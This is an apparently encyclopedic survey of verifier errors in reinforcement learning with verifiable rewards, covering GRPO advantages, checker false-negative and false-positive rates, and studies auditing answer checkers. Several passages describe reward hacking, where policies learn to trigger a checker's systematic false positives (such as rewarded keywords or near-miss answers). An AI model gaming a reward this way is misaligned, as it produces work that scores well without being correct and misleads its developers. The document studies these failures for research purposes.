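# Verifier errors and spurious rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

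## How a checker's verdict trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a method for training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program called the verifier, or checker, marks each one right or wrong. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like those marked right more probable. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where answer keys or tests are easy to find. It underlies most open "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer.

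*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers' mistakes, their effects on training and the remedies for them. Oddly, some models score higher on mathematics tests after training with random rewards. Researchers including Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, have tried to explain why. Understanding either subject requires knowing how a single 0 or 1 from a checker changes a model.

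### One training step

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different responses. The model being trained is called the policy, and each response sampled from it is called a rollout.

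*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The problem asks for the numerator, which is 14. Suppose the policy writes eight responses, of which two end in 14 and six end in something else.

The verifier first extracts the final answer from each response. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) popularised the method, told its model to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) took the last number in the response as the answer to grade-school word problems. The verifier then compares the extracted answer with the stored reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the working, so a response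 that reaches the correct answer through two algebra errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no errors.

The usual algorithm for turning these rewards into a change in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. The advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

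$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that response, $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean. In the example the mean is 2/8, or 0.25. If one computes the standard deviation as Chen and colleagues do, dividing by $G$, it comes to $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each of the two rewarded responses then has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each of the other six has $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight numbers sum to zero.

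Leaving aside some refinements, the update to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y_i$ to question $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response ends in the wrong number, a correct line of algebra in it becomes less probable along with the mistake. The method relies on averaging over many rollouts, where correct lines should appear more often in rewarded responses than in unrewarded ones.

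The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". A single verdict therefore changes all eight advantages. If the checker had rejected one of the two correct responses because it spelled out "fourteen", that response's advantage would have fallen from 1.73 to −0.38, and the other correct response's advantage would have risen to 2.65.

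When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards give no gradient and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no errors. A policy with a 5 percent chance of solving a question will fail all eight times in 66 percent of groups, and one with a 95 percent chance will succeed all eight times just as often. At a 50 percent chance, all eight rewards are equal in fewer than 1 percent of groups. RLVR therefore learns mostly from questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the policy never solves a question, a correct checker gives it no answer to reinforce, but a checker that wrongly accepts one of the eight failures gives that failure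 an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example.

Two other parts of GRPO restrain the update. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a term that "penalises deviation from a reference policy", usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Clipping limits how much one update may change the probability of any token, which keeps training stable.

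DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, went through this cycle 10,400 times. It generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions per cycle, for a total of about 5.3 million responses, far more than people could have marked.

### The models and the tests

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to respond to requests. This typically involves supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then reinforcement learning based on human preferences. RLVR can start from either kind of model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, while Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR last, after fine-tuning on examples and on preferences.

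Most research on verifier errors and random rewards uses open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a Qwen-Math line with extra training on mathematical text. Llama comes from Meta, and OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit organisation that also made Tülu 3 and publishes its training data as well as its models. A label such as 7B means that a model has 7 billion parameters. Most models in these experiments have between one billion and a few dozen billion parameters, while the base model of R1-Zero has 671 billion, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

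The tests come from school mathematics competitions. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are multiple-choice papers for secondary-school students, and the best scorers go on to the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's two AIME papers contain only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The MATH dataset holds 12,500 problems, which according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) come from the AMC, the AIME and related contests and span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. To get more training data, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the dataset's 5,000 test problems into their training set. They kept the remaining 500 for evaluation, and other researchers adopted this subset, known as MATH-500. R1-Zero scored 95.9 percent on it, so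 it no longer separates strong models, but smaller models still have room to improve.

Scores on these tests usually take the form pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. To estimate it, one samples $n$ responses to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the number $c$ that are correct, and averages over problems the quantity

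$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With the eight responses of the earlier example, two of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 0.79. The formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They warn that substituting the measured pass@1 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate, which is 0.68 in this example.

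### What does the checking

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The test may compare strings, allow a numerical tolerance or use computer algebra to determine whether two expressions are equal. Published descriptions of GRPO often reduce all of these steps to a single function. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, writes the reward as 1 if "is_equivalent" holds and 0 otherwise. Most of the practical difficulty is in implementing that function. For example, a checker needs some rule to treat the strings "1/2" and "0.5" as the same number.

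An execution-based checker runs the response. For a programming task, it runs the program on a series of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, it passes the text to a proof checker such as Lean. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the HumanEval set of 164 programming problems in 2021, argued that comparing a program with a reference solution cannot work, because a great many different programs do the same job. They instead gave each problem unit tests, 7.7 on average. A program that passes is known to behave correctly only on the inputs tested.

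A model-based verifier is a language model that receives the question, the response and usually the reference answer, and outputs a judgement. Some are general-purpose models that follow a written prompt, and others are trained specifically for the task. They can handle answers that rules don't cover, such as an explanation in prose. But they reintroduce a learned model to judge responses, which RLVR was meant to remove.

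### Why developers trusted the rewards

Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR in November 2024. Until then, reinforcement learning for language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score responses. They kept the same objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Their 8B model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH. The 70B model did not improve on GSM8K.

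Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger gain. R1-Zero, trained from a base model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent pass@1 on AIME 2024.

DeepSeek used rules for these rewards because its researchers had found that neural reward models were open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. When they later trained the full R1 model for helpfulness as well, they used a reward model for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against it could lead to hacking. A fixed rule seems to prevent this, since it checks only whether the number in the box is 14, however fluent the prose around it. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal present RLVR as nearly eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot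 trick a compiler or a proof checker.

This is a good argument against reward models, and Lambert and colleagues found support for it when adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made their results worse. But its supporters concluded too much from it. A compiler may be impossible to trick, but a program's reward comes from a handful of tests, and an incorrect program can pass them. A checker can also be hard to game and still be inaccurate. One that rejects every answer written as a decimal gives the policy nothing to exploit, but it marks correct work wrong thousands of times in a training run. *DeepSeekMath* had already raised the problem in early 2024, noting that current algorithms "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function" although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable. The advantage formula has no term for uncertainty about the reward, so a mistaken 0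 has the same effect as a correct 0.

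## What counts as a verifier error

To call a reward mistaken, one must compare it with the reward that the response should have received. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, imagine a ground-truth verifier that always gives the right reward. Write $r^*$ for its verdict on a response and $\tilde{r}$ for the verdict of the actual checker, each of them either 0 or 1. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, so that $r^*=0$ but $\tilde{r}=1$. A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, so that $r^*=1$ but $\tilde{r}=0$. The two rates are conditional probabilities:

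$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$$

The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker rewards, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

Developers can rarely compute $r^*$, and if they easily could, they would train on it. Egashira and colleagues ran their experiments on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because ordinary arithmetic gives the true answer. This let them track both the faulty checker's reward and the oracle reward, which is the average of $r^*$ over the policy's responses.

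### Correct by what standard

Gupta and Joshi point out that defining $r^*$ is already a choice. In the earlier example, where two algebra errors cancel out to give the right answer, a checker that rewards the response is correct if the designer cares only about final answers, but gives a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses end in the right number, 10 of them by flawed steps, and that the checker rewards exactly those 40. Its false-positive rate is zero under the final-answer standard. Under the valid-reasoning standard, 70 responses are wrong and the checker rewards 10 of them, so the rate is 14.3 percent. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers usually adopt the final-answer standard, so a low published false-positive rate is not evidence that the rewarded reasoning was sound.

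The other case is a response of 0.5 where the reference answer is 1/2. These are the same number, so a rejection looks like a plain false negative. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. A rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because the stored answer was written as 448/15625, although the two are exactly equal.

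But if the question had asked for a fraction in lowest terms, a teacher could fairly mark the decimal wrong. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining a verifier as a function that returns 1 when the response is equivalent to the reference answer *given the question*, but it makes the question an optional input. A checker that never receives the question can't account for whether the form of the answer mattered. Rounding raises the same problem, because 0.33 is not equal to 1/3 but may be all that a question about measurements requires.

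In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) handles such cases by writing a contract for each of four answer checkers, listing the forms of answer the checker is meant to handle. If a checker's contract doesn't cover finding an answer inside a box, Xin treats its rejection of a boxed answer as an ambiguity in the specification rather than an error. Xin concedes that assigning the contracts took judgement, and published them so that others could contest them. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, even within that paper. Xin counts the rejection of unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, as a false negative, but later lists such fractions among "mathematical non-equivalences".

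A checker may also crash or run out of time and return no verdict. Xin counts these failures separately, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. During training, if the software turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0, failing to return a verdict on a correct response has the same effect as wrongly rejecting it.

### Three figures under one name

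Even researchers who agree on the standard use "error rate" for different quantities. Suppose a model writes 500 responses, of which 300 are correct, and the checker rejects 52 of the correct ones and all 200 wrong ones, for 252 rejections in total. The 52 false negatives are 10.4 percent of all responses, 20.6 percent of rejections and 17.3 percent of correct responses, and only the last figure is the false-negative rate as defined above.

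The other two figures depend on how often the model is correct. Suppose the model improves until 450 of its 500 responses are correct, while the checker still rejects 17.3 percent of correct responses.

| False negatives as a share of | 300 of 500 correct | 450 of 500 correct |
|---|---|---|
| all responses | 52/500 = 10.4% | 78/500 = 15.6% |
| correct responses (the false-negative rate) | 52/300 = 17.3% | 78/450 = 17.3% |
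| rejected responses | 52/252 = 20.6% | 78/128 = 60.9% |

Measured by its rejections, the checker now looks three times as bad, although nothing about it has changed.

Cai and colleagues found 52 false negatives when they applied a rule-based checker to 500 responses on MATH-500. They reported this as a "marginal" rate of 10.4 percent of all responses. The false-negative rate must be higher unless all 500 responses were correct. For a language model acting as judge, they reported 81 false negatives (16.2 percent) and 168 false positives (33.6 percent). Since at least 81 of the responses were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so the judge's false-positive rate was at least 168/419, or about 40 percent.

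Xu and colleagues had a model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the responses that had a boxed answer, and two other language models agreed that 87,000 of those rejected responses, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The paper's abstract describes this as over 38 percent of "model-generated responses", but 87,000 is less than 9 percent of the more than one million responses generated. Xin cites the 38 percent as a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Of the 95,000 questions with at least one of these rejections, 42.1 percent had a correct response among the rejected ones.

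The distinction matters because the theory of noisy rewards uses the conditional rates. For example, Youden's J measures how much of the learning signal remains after random errors, and it equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Putting Xu and colleagues' 38.5 percent into that formula would greatly overstate how much of the signal is lost.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

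Two checkers with the same error rates can make different mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the question or response. Experimenters usually produce random errors by flipping the true reward with a fixed probability. The probability of a systematic error also depends on what the question or response contains. To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues built checkers that rewarded any response containing the word "python", rewarded any wrong answer close enough to the right one, or rejected correct answers written in English.

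Xin found a systematic error in a checker that compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested it on 1,287 numbers that were each off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Its average false-positive rate of 16.0 percent therefore depends only on how many large answers the test included. The checker would have made no errors on the same test using grade-school problems with answers below 10,000.

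If a verifier error depends on the policy's response, the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger that never appears in a rollout earns no reward, so it has no effect on training.

Whether a false positive is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", the base models they trained learned to write Python-like code. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word during training, so its false-positive rate was zero. Exploitability also varies in degree. A checker that rewarded any response within a certain length range was hard to exploit, and in most settings the false-positive rate stayed below 30 percent. The rate rose higher when the range was near 300,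 the length at which responses also settled under a correct checker.

Unlike false positives, false negatives don't reward wrong responses. The policy can still learn to write its correct answers in a form that the checker accepts.

### Flips per response and per question

Experimenters who add random errors must also choose whether to flip the reward for each response independently or flip the rewards for all responses to a question together. At a rate of 10 percent, both methods make a tenth of the rewards wrong. If each question has a group of eight responses, independent flips put at least one wrong reward into 57 percent of groups ($1-0.9^8$), but almost never corrupt a whole group. Flipping by question reverses every reward in 10 percent of groups and leaves the other groups unchanged.

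In the earlier example of two correct responses and six wrong ones, inverting the rewards changes the advantage of the correct responses from 1.73 to −1.73, and that of the wrong ones from −0.58 to 0.58. The update for that question then points in exactly the wrong direction. Sampling more responses to it would not help, because their rewards would all be inverted too. Only the rewards from other questions can outweigh the error.

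Flips by question are hard to classify under these definitions. If the same questions are affected throughout a run, the errors depend on the question, so they are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition. Gupta and Joshi also count some errors tied to particular questions as systematic, yet they discuss flips by question together with random errors. That grouping is defensible because a policy has no control over whether it gets a flipped question.

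Real checkers seem to lie somewhere between the two methods. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors on the same question were no more alike than errors on different questions, and 1 would mean that the checker always erred on all eight responses or on none. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight responses with a correlation of 0.53 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

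$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

One plausible cause is that responses to the same question tend to share a form. If the answer is a square root and the checker handles square roots badly, it may misjudge all eight responses. But Xin did not separate this effect from that of differences in difficulty. For example, a false negative requires a correct response, so questions that the model never solves produce none. Pooling these questions with easier ones creates some correlation even if the checker errs independently on each response.

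### Why an error rate can change during training

The false-positive rate is an average over the wrong responses that the policy currently writes:

$$\rho^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,\tilde{r}(x,y) \mid r^*(x,y)=0\,\right]$$

If errors are random, every wrong response has the same chance of a reward, so the average chance stays the same whatever the policy writes. If the checker's only error is to reward every wrong response that contains a certain trigger, the average is the share of wrong responses that contain the trigger, which training can change.

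Suppose a checker rewards any response that opens with "Certainly". An auditor samples 1,000 wrong responses from the model before training, finds that 20 open that way, and reports a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Training then rewards this opening every time, so it becomes more common. Once every response begins with "Certainly", the false-positive rate is 100 percent, even though the checker has not changed.

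Egashira and colleagues observed changes of this size. With the checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50 of a 500-step run. With the checker that rejected English, the false-negative rate started near 100 percent and fell quickly as the models found ways around the rule. An audit before training would have badly understated the false positives and overstated how long the false negatives would last. A lower starting rate also does not guarantee a better result. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial false-positive rate fell but the trained models did worse.

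According to Gupta and Joshi, nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without a reference answer correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. That study compared different models and did not follow one model through training. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar decline for checkers with a reference answer as a hypothesis. They recommend that researchers measure both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

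## Why answer checkers reject correct answers, and how often

A rule-based answer checker can reject a correct answer because of an error in extracting it, converting it to a standard form, or comparing it with the reference answer. A thorough checker compares the two answers as text, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions, and gives the reward at the first match. Some checkers leave out the later comparisons, and none covers every way of writing a correct answer.

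### Where a correct answer gets lost

A checker can reject a correct answer because it fails to extract it from the response. On the earlier fraction problem, a response might end "The numerator is 14, because 14/35 = 2/5." Lambert and colleagues' rule of taking the last number would pick out 5 and reject the response. A checker that looks for a boxed answer avoids this mistake, but it rejects the same answer if the model omits the box. When Xin put the words "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three checker configurations accepted only 28 to 49 percent of them. Xin classed these rejections as ambiguities in the specification, but a policy in training would still lose the reward.

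Normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a markup language with several commands for the same fraction, so a normaliser must also treat those commands as equivalent. It fails when an answer contains a harmless difference that is missing from its list. In Xin's tests, Math-Verify, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face, accepted the fraction 1/2 but rejected it when a full stop followed. Xu and colleagues found similar failures with a different checker, which rejected 18.8 when the reference answer was 18.8°, and $n$ when the reference answer was $N=n$.

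The text comparison then accepts only identical strings. It can't match 1000 with $10^3$, or a list of solutions with the same list in another order. Some checkers rely mainly on string matching, including the one that comes with verl, a popular framework for reinforcement learning, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

A numerical comparison matches 1000 with $10^3$ by converting both to decimals and allowing a small difference, but it ignores units. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a problem asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is $\pi/4$, and the model answers 45°. The angles are equal, but the comparison fails because it compares about 0.785 with 45. Rounding can also lead to rejection. Xu and colleagues list 1.3% for 1.27% as a false negative, though the two differ by more than 2 percent. A tolerance wide enough to accept that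 answer would also accept many wrong ones.

In the last comparison, a computer algebra system parses both answers, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This can match $\frac{1-p^2}{3}$ with $\frac{-p^2+1}{3}$, but it depends on the parser reading the notation correctly. One of Huang and colleagues' questions was how many points inside an $n$-sided polygon lie on two diagonals. The reference answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 corners from $n$, and the model gave the equivalent answer $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$. The check fails if the parser reads $C_n^4$ as a variable raised to the fourth power.

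All three comparisons fail on answers written in prose. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer is "odd". Anyone who has read the question can see that the two agree, but neither contains a number or formula to compare.

### Error rates on models' own responses

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer. To test those judgements, two people labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from a general science set. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels show only whether a response matches the reference answer, so the study does not count cases where the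 reference answer itself is wrong.

The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They reported recall, the share of correct responses that a checker accepts. Subtracting recall from one gives the false-negative rate:

| Training set | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
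| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| Average of these four | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

Verl's checker rejects 14 percent of correct responses on average, a figure that is given in the paper's introduction as the average for rule-based checkers in general. The other two checkers, which can interpret LaTeX, reject about half as many. A one-point gap between those two means little, because GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect.

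The checkers do far worse on general science. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance whose answers take less regular forms, verl's checker rejects about two-thirds of correct responses. Math-Verify, which is slightly better than the other two on mathematics, rejects more than half and does worse than the Qwen-Math checker. A developer who chooses a checker by its results on mathematics could therefore choose the wrong one for science.

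The 87,000 correct answers that Xu and colleagues found among 226,000 rejections also give a rough lower limit on the false-negative rate. Of the roughly one million responses in their study, about 774,000 were not among those rejections. If the checker accepted all of these and all were correct, the 87,000 would make up about 10 percent of all correct responses. The real rate is higher if any of the 774,000 were wrong or lacked a boxed answer.

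The count of 87,000 is conservative, because a response was counted only if both labelling models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 Mini, judged it correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the included responses by hand and found one mistake. This is good evidence that the false negatives they counted are real, but they did not look for others that the two models had missed.

Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives and no false positives in 500 responses, which also puts the rate of rejected correct answers above 10 percent. Together, the three studies suggest that rule-based checkers reject between 5 and 20 percent of correct answers in mathematics, depending on the checker and the questions.

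The share of rejections that are mistaken varies more. In a random sample of Math-Verify's rejections, Huang and colleagues found that about 17 percent were correct answers, compared with Xu and colleagues' 38.5 percent. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Xu and colleagues used Big-Math, which combines problems from many sources, and the share exceeded 50 percent for one of them, CN_K12.

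### Rewriting answers that are known to be correct

All of these studies needed a person or a model to decide which responses were correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, that is certainly a false negative. Xin collected 4,990 distinct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately made the answer wrong. Four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

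Two of the configurations were settings of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The third was a text normaliser derived from the DeepSeekMath code. The fourth compared answers as text, as numbers and as symbols in turn. The four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the harmless rewrites.

Xin describes this as a spread on identical inputs, but that isn't quite right. Each checker's score leaves out the kinds of rewrite that its contract does not cover, so the number of rewrites behind a score ranges from 22,953 to 31,266. Xin also published how the checkers handled the omitted rewrites, which makes it possible to add them back:

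| Checker | Accepted, within its contract | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Text, number and symbol in turn | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |

The text normaliser loses its lead because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, forms its contract did not require it to accept. The gap between the two Math-Verify settings grows to 38 points, so someone who reports using Math-Verify without naming the setting leaves out a choice that greatly affects the results.

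Unlike the others, the checker with three comparisons never rejected a harmless rewrite within its contract. It failed only by returning no verdict, which it did for every set and every unreduced fraction. A developer could detect these failures and send the responses to another checker, but could not tell a wrong rejection from a correct one by looking at the checker's output.

Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings rather than difficult mathematics. Spaces and punctuation account for 93 percent of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74 percent of those of the plain setting. But these shares depend on the mix of tests. About half of the 31,266 rewrites changed spaces or punctuation, and only 634 involved sets. The LaTeX setting rejected both kinds at almost the same rate, 37.2 percent for spaces and punctuation and 37.5 percent for sets. Stripping full stops is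 easy and well worth doing, but the test cannot show how many rewards it would save in training.

Math-Verify rejected 20 percent of Xin's rewrites in its default LaTeX setting, and about 7 percent of the correct mathematics responses in Huang and colleagues' study. Models don't usually write answers in the forms that Xin designed to make checkers fail.

Xin's second audit, which measured correlation within groups, applied four simpler rules to real responses. The average reward was 0.247 with exact text matching, 0.260 after normalising the text, 0.262 after also adding numerical tolerance, and 0.263 with the most flexible rule, which also parsed fractions and ignored the order of lists. If the flexible rule's verdicts are correct, exact matching lost about 6 percent of the rewards the model earned, and normalised matching lost about 1 percent.

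These losses are small compared with the spread on rewritten answers. Xin attributes the agreement to clean, boxed answers, which all four rules handle alike. The comparison misses any correct answer that all four rejected, so it cannot replace Huang and colleagues' figures. But it suggests that basic normalisation recovers most of the correct answers that simple rules can recover, at least for a small model on these questions.

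### The answers and models that lose most

Xu and colleagues sorted their false negatives into seven classes. The largest was language, where the reference answer or the response contains words. Formatting came second, and third was notation, as when one answer is written as an interval, $(-\infty,-5)$, and the other as an inequality, $k<-5$. The text normaliser rejected 35 percent of Xin's rewrites with square roots and 25 percent of those that converted between fractions and decimals. Whole numbers are the easiest answers to check, which is one reason the AIME is convenient for testing models.

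Two people also labelled 5,556 of the responses in Xin's second audit. Xin deliberately included many on which the rules disagreed, so the results show which rule suits which kind of answer, not how often errors occur in training. No one rule was best for every type. For answers with a unit written out in LaTeX text, exact matching agreed with the human labels only 60 percent of the time, while numerical comparison always agreed. For intervals and ordered lists, comparing normalised text did slightly better than the flexible rule, agreeing with the labels 96.0 percent of the time against 93.3 percent. The two annotators agreed on all 200 responses that both labelled, though Xin warns that such perfect agreement is unusual when some cases are ambiguous.

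The kind of answer may also affect whether a checker's errors are isolated or clustered on the same questions. Xin's correlation between errors on the same question is 0.53 overall, but it is close to zero for answers with units, 0.38 for small numbers, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin states that these correlations come from the checkers' verdicts and do not depend on the human labels, but does not explain how verdicts alone could show which were errors. If the calculation counted every rejection as an error, it would mostly measure how hard the questions were. The figures for different answer types therefore need confirmation from labelled data.

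Checkers also seem to reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. In Huang and colleagues' study, Math-Verify accepted an average of 92 percent of correct responses from two reasoning models and a higher share from two weaker models. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because strong models solve complex problems that weak ones fail, and checkers handle the answers to those problems badly. Xin cites the same result but attributes it to stronger models writing correct answers in more varied forms. The averages fit both explanations, but comparing strong and weak models only on questions that both solve could distinguish them. If Huang and colleagues are right, most of the gap should disappear.

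Under either explanation, false negatives should become more common as training improves a model. Xu and colleagues trained two 7B Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions and had language models relabel the responses. By the end, 46.7 percent of the questions for one model and 50.5 percent for the other had produced at least one false negative. The researchers suggest that this share rose because the models were exploring more varied answer formats. But the share is cumulative and can only rise, so the increase isn't evidence that errors became more frequent. On average, about 20 percent of rollouts were false negatives, which is a better indication of the scale. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to about 50 percent of the questions, while the language models rejected every response to only 35 percent.

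These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had rarely answered correctly, which is a common way to find useful training problems. But when a rule-based checker grades the answers, a question can look hard because the checker rejects correct ones. Filtering for difficulty then selects the questions that the checker handles worst. Developers can avoid this by dropping questions whose answers are hard to check, and Xu and colleagues say that developers often do this. The model then gets no practice on those questions.

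### When rule-based checkers accept wrong answers

False positives are much rarer. In Huang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, each checker had a precision of at least 98.8 percent, meaning that at least 98.8 percent of the responses it accepted were correct. Precision differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8 percent and accepted 87.7 percent of correct responses. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, these figures imply that it accepts about 702 correct responses and 9 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of more than 4 percent. If only 500 are correct, they imply a rate of about 1 percent.

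The clearest false positives come from numerical tolerance. Of the four configurations in Xin's first audit, only the one with three comparisons accepted answers that were off by one, and only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Its tolerance was one part in 10,000, so it accepts a wider range of wrong answers as the correct answer gets larger. For example, if a problem asks for the number of possible five-card poker hands, which is 2,598,960, this checker would accept any whole number within 259 of that. Competition problems often ask for large counts, and miscounting by one is an ordinary mistake. Comparing whole numbers exactly and keeping the tolerance for decimals would remove this error without rejecting any correct count.

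## How often unit tests and model judges accept wrong answers

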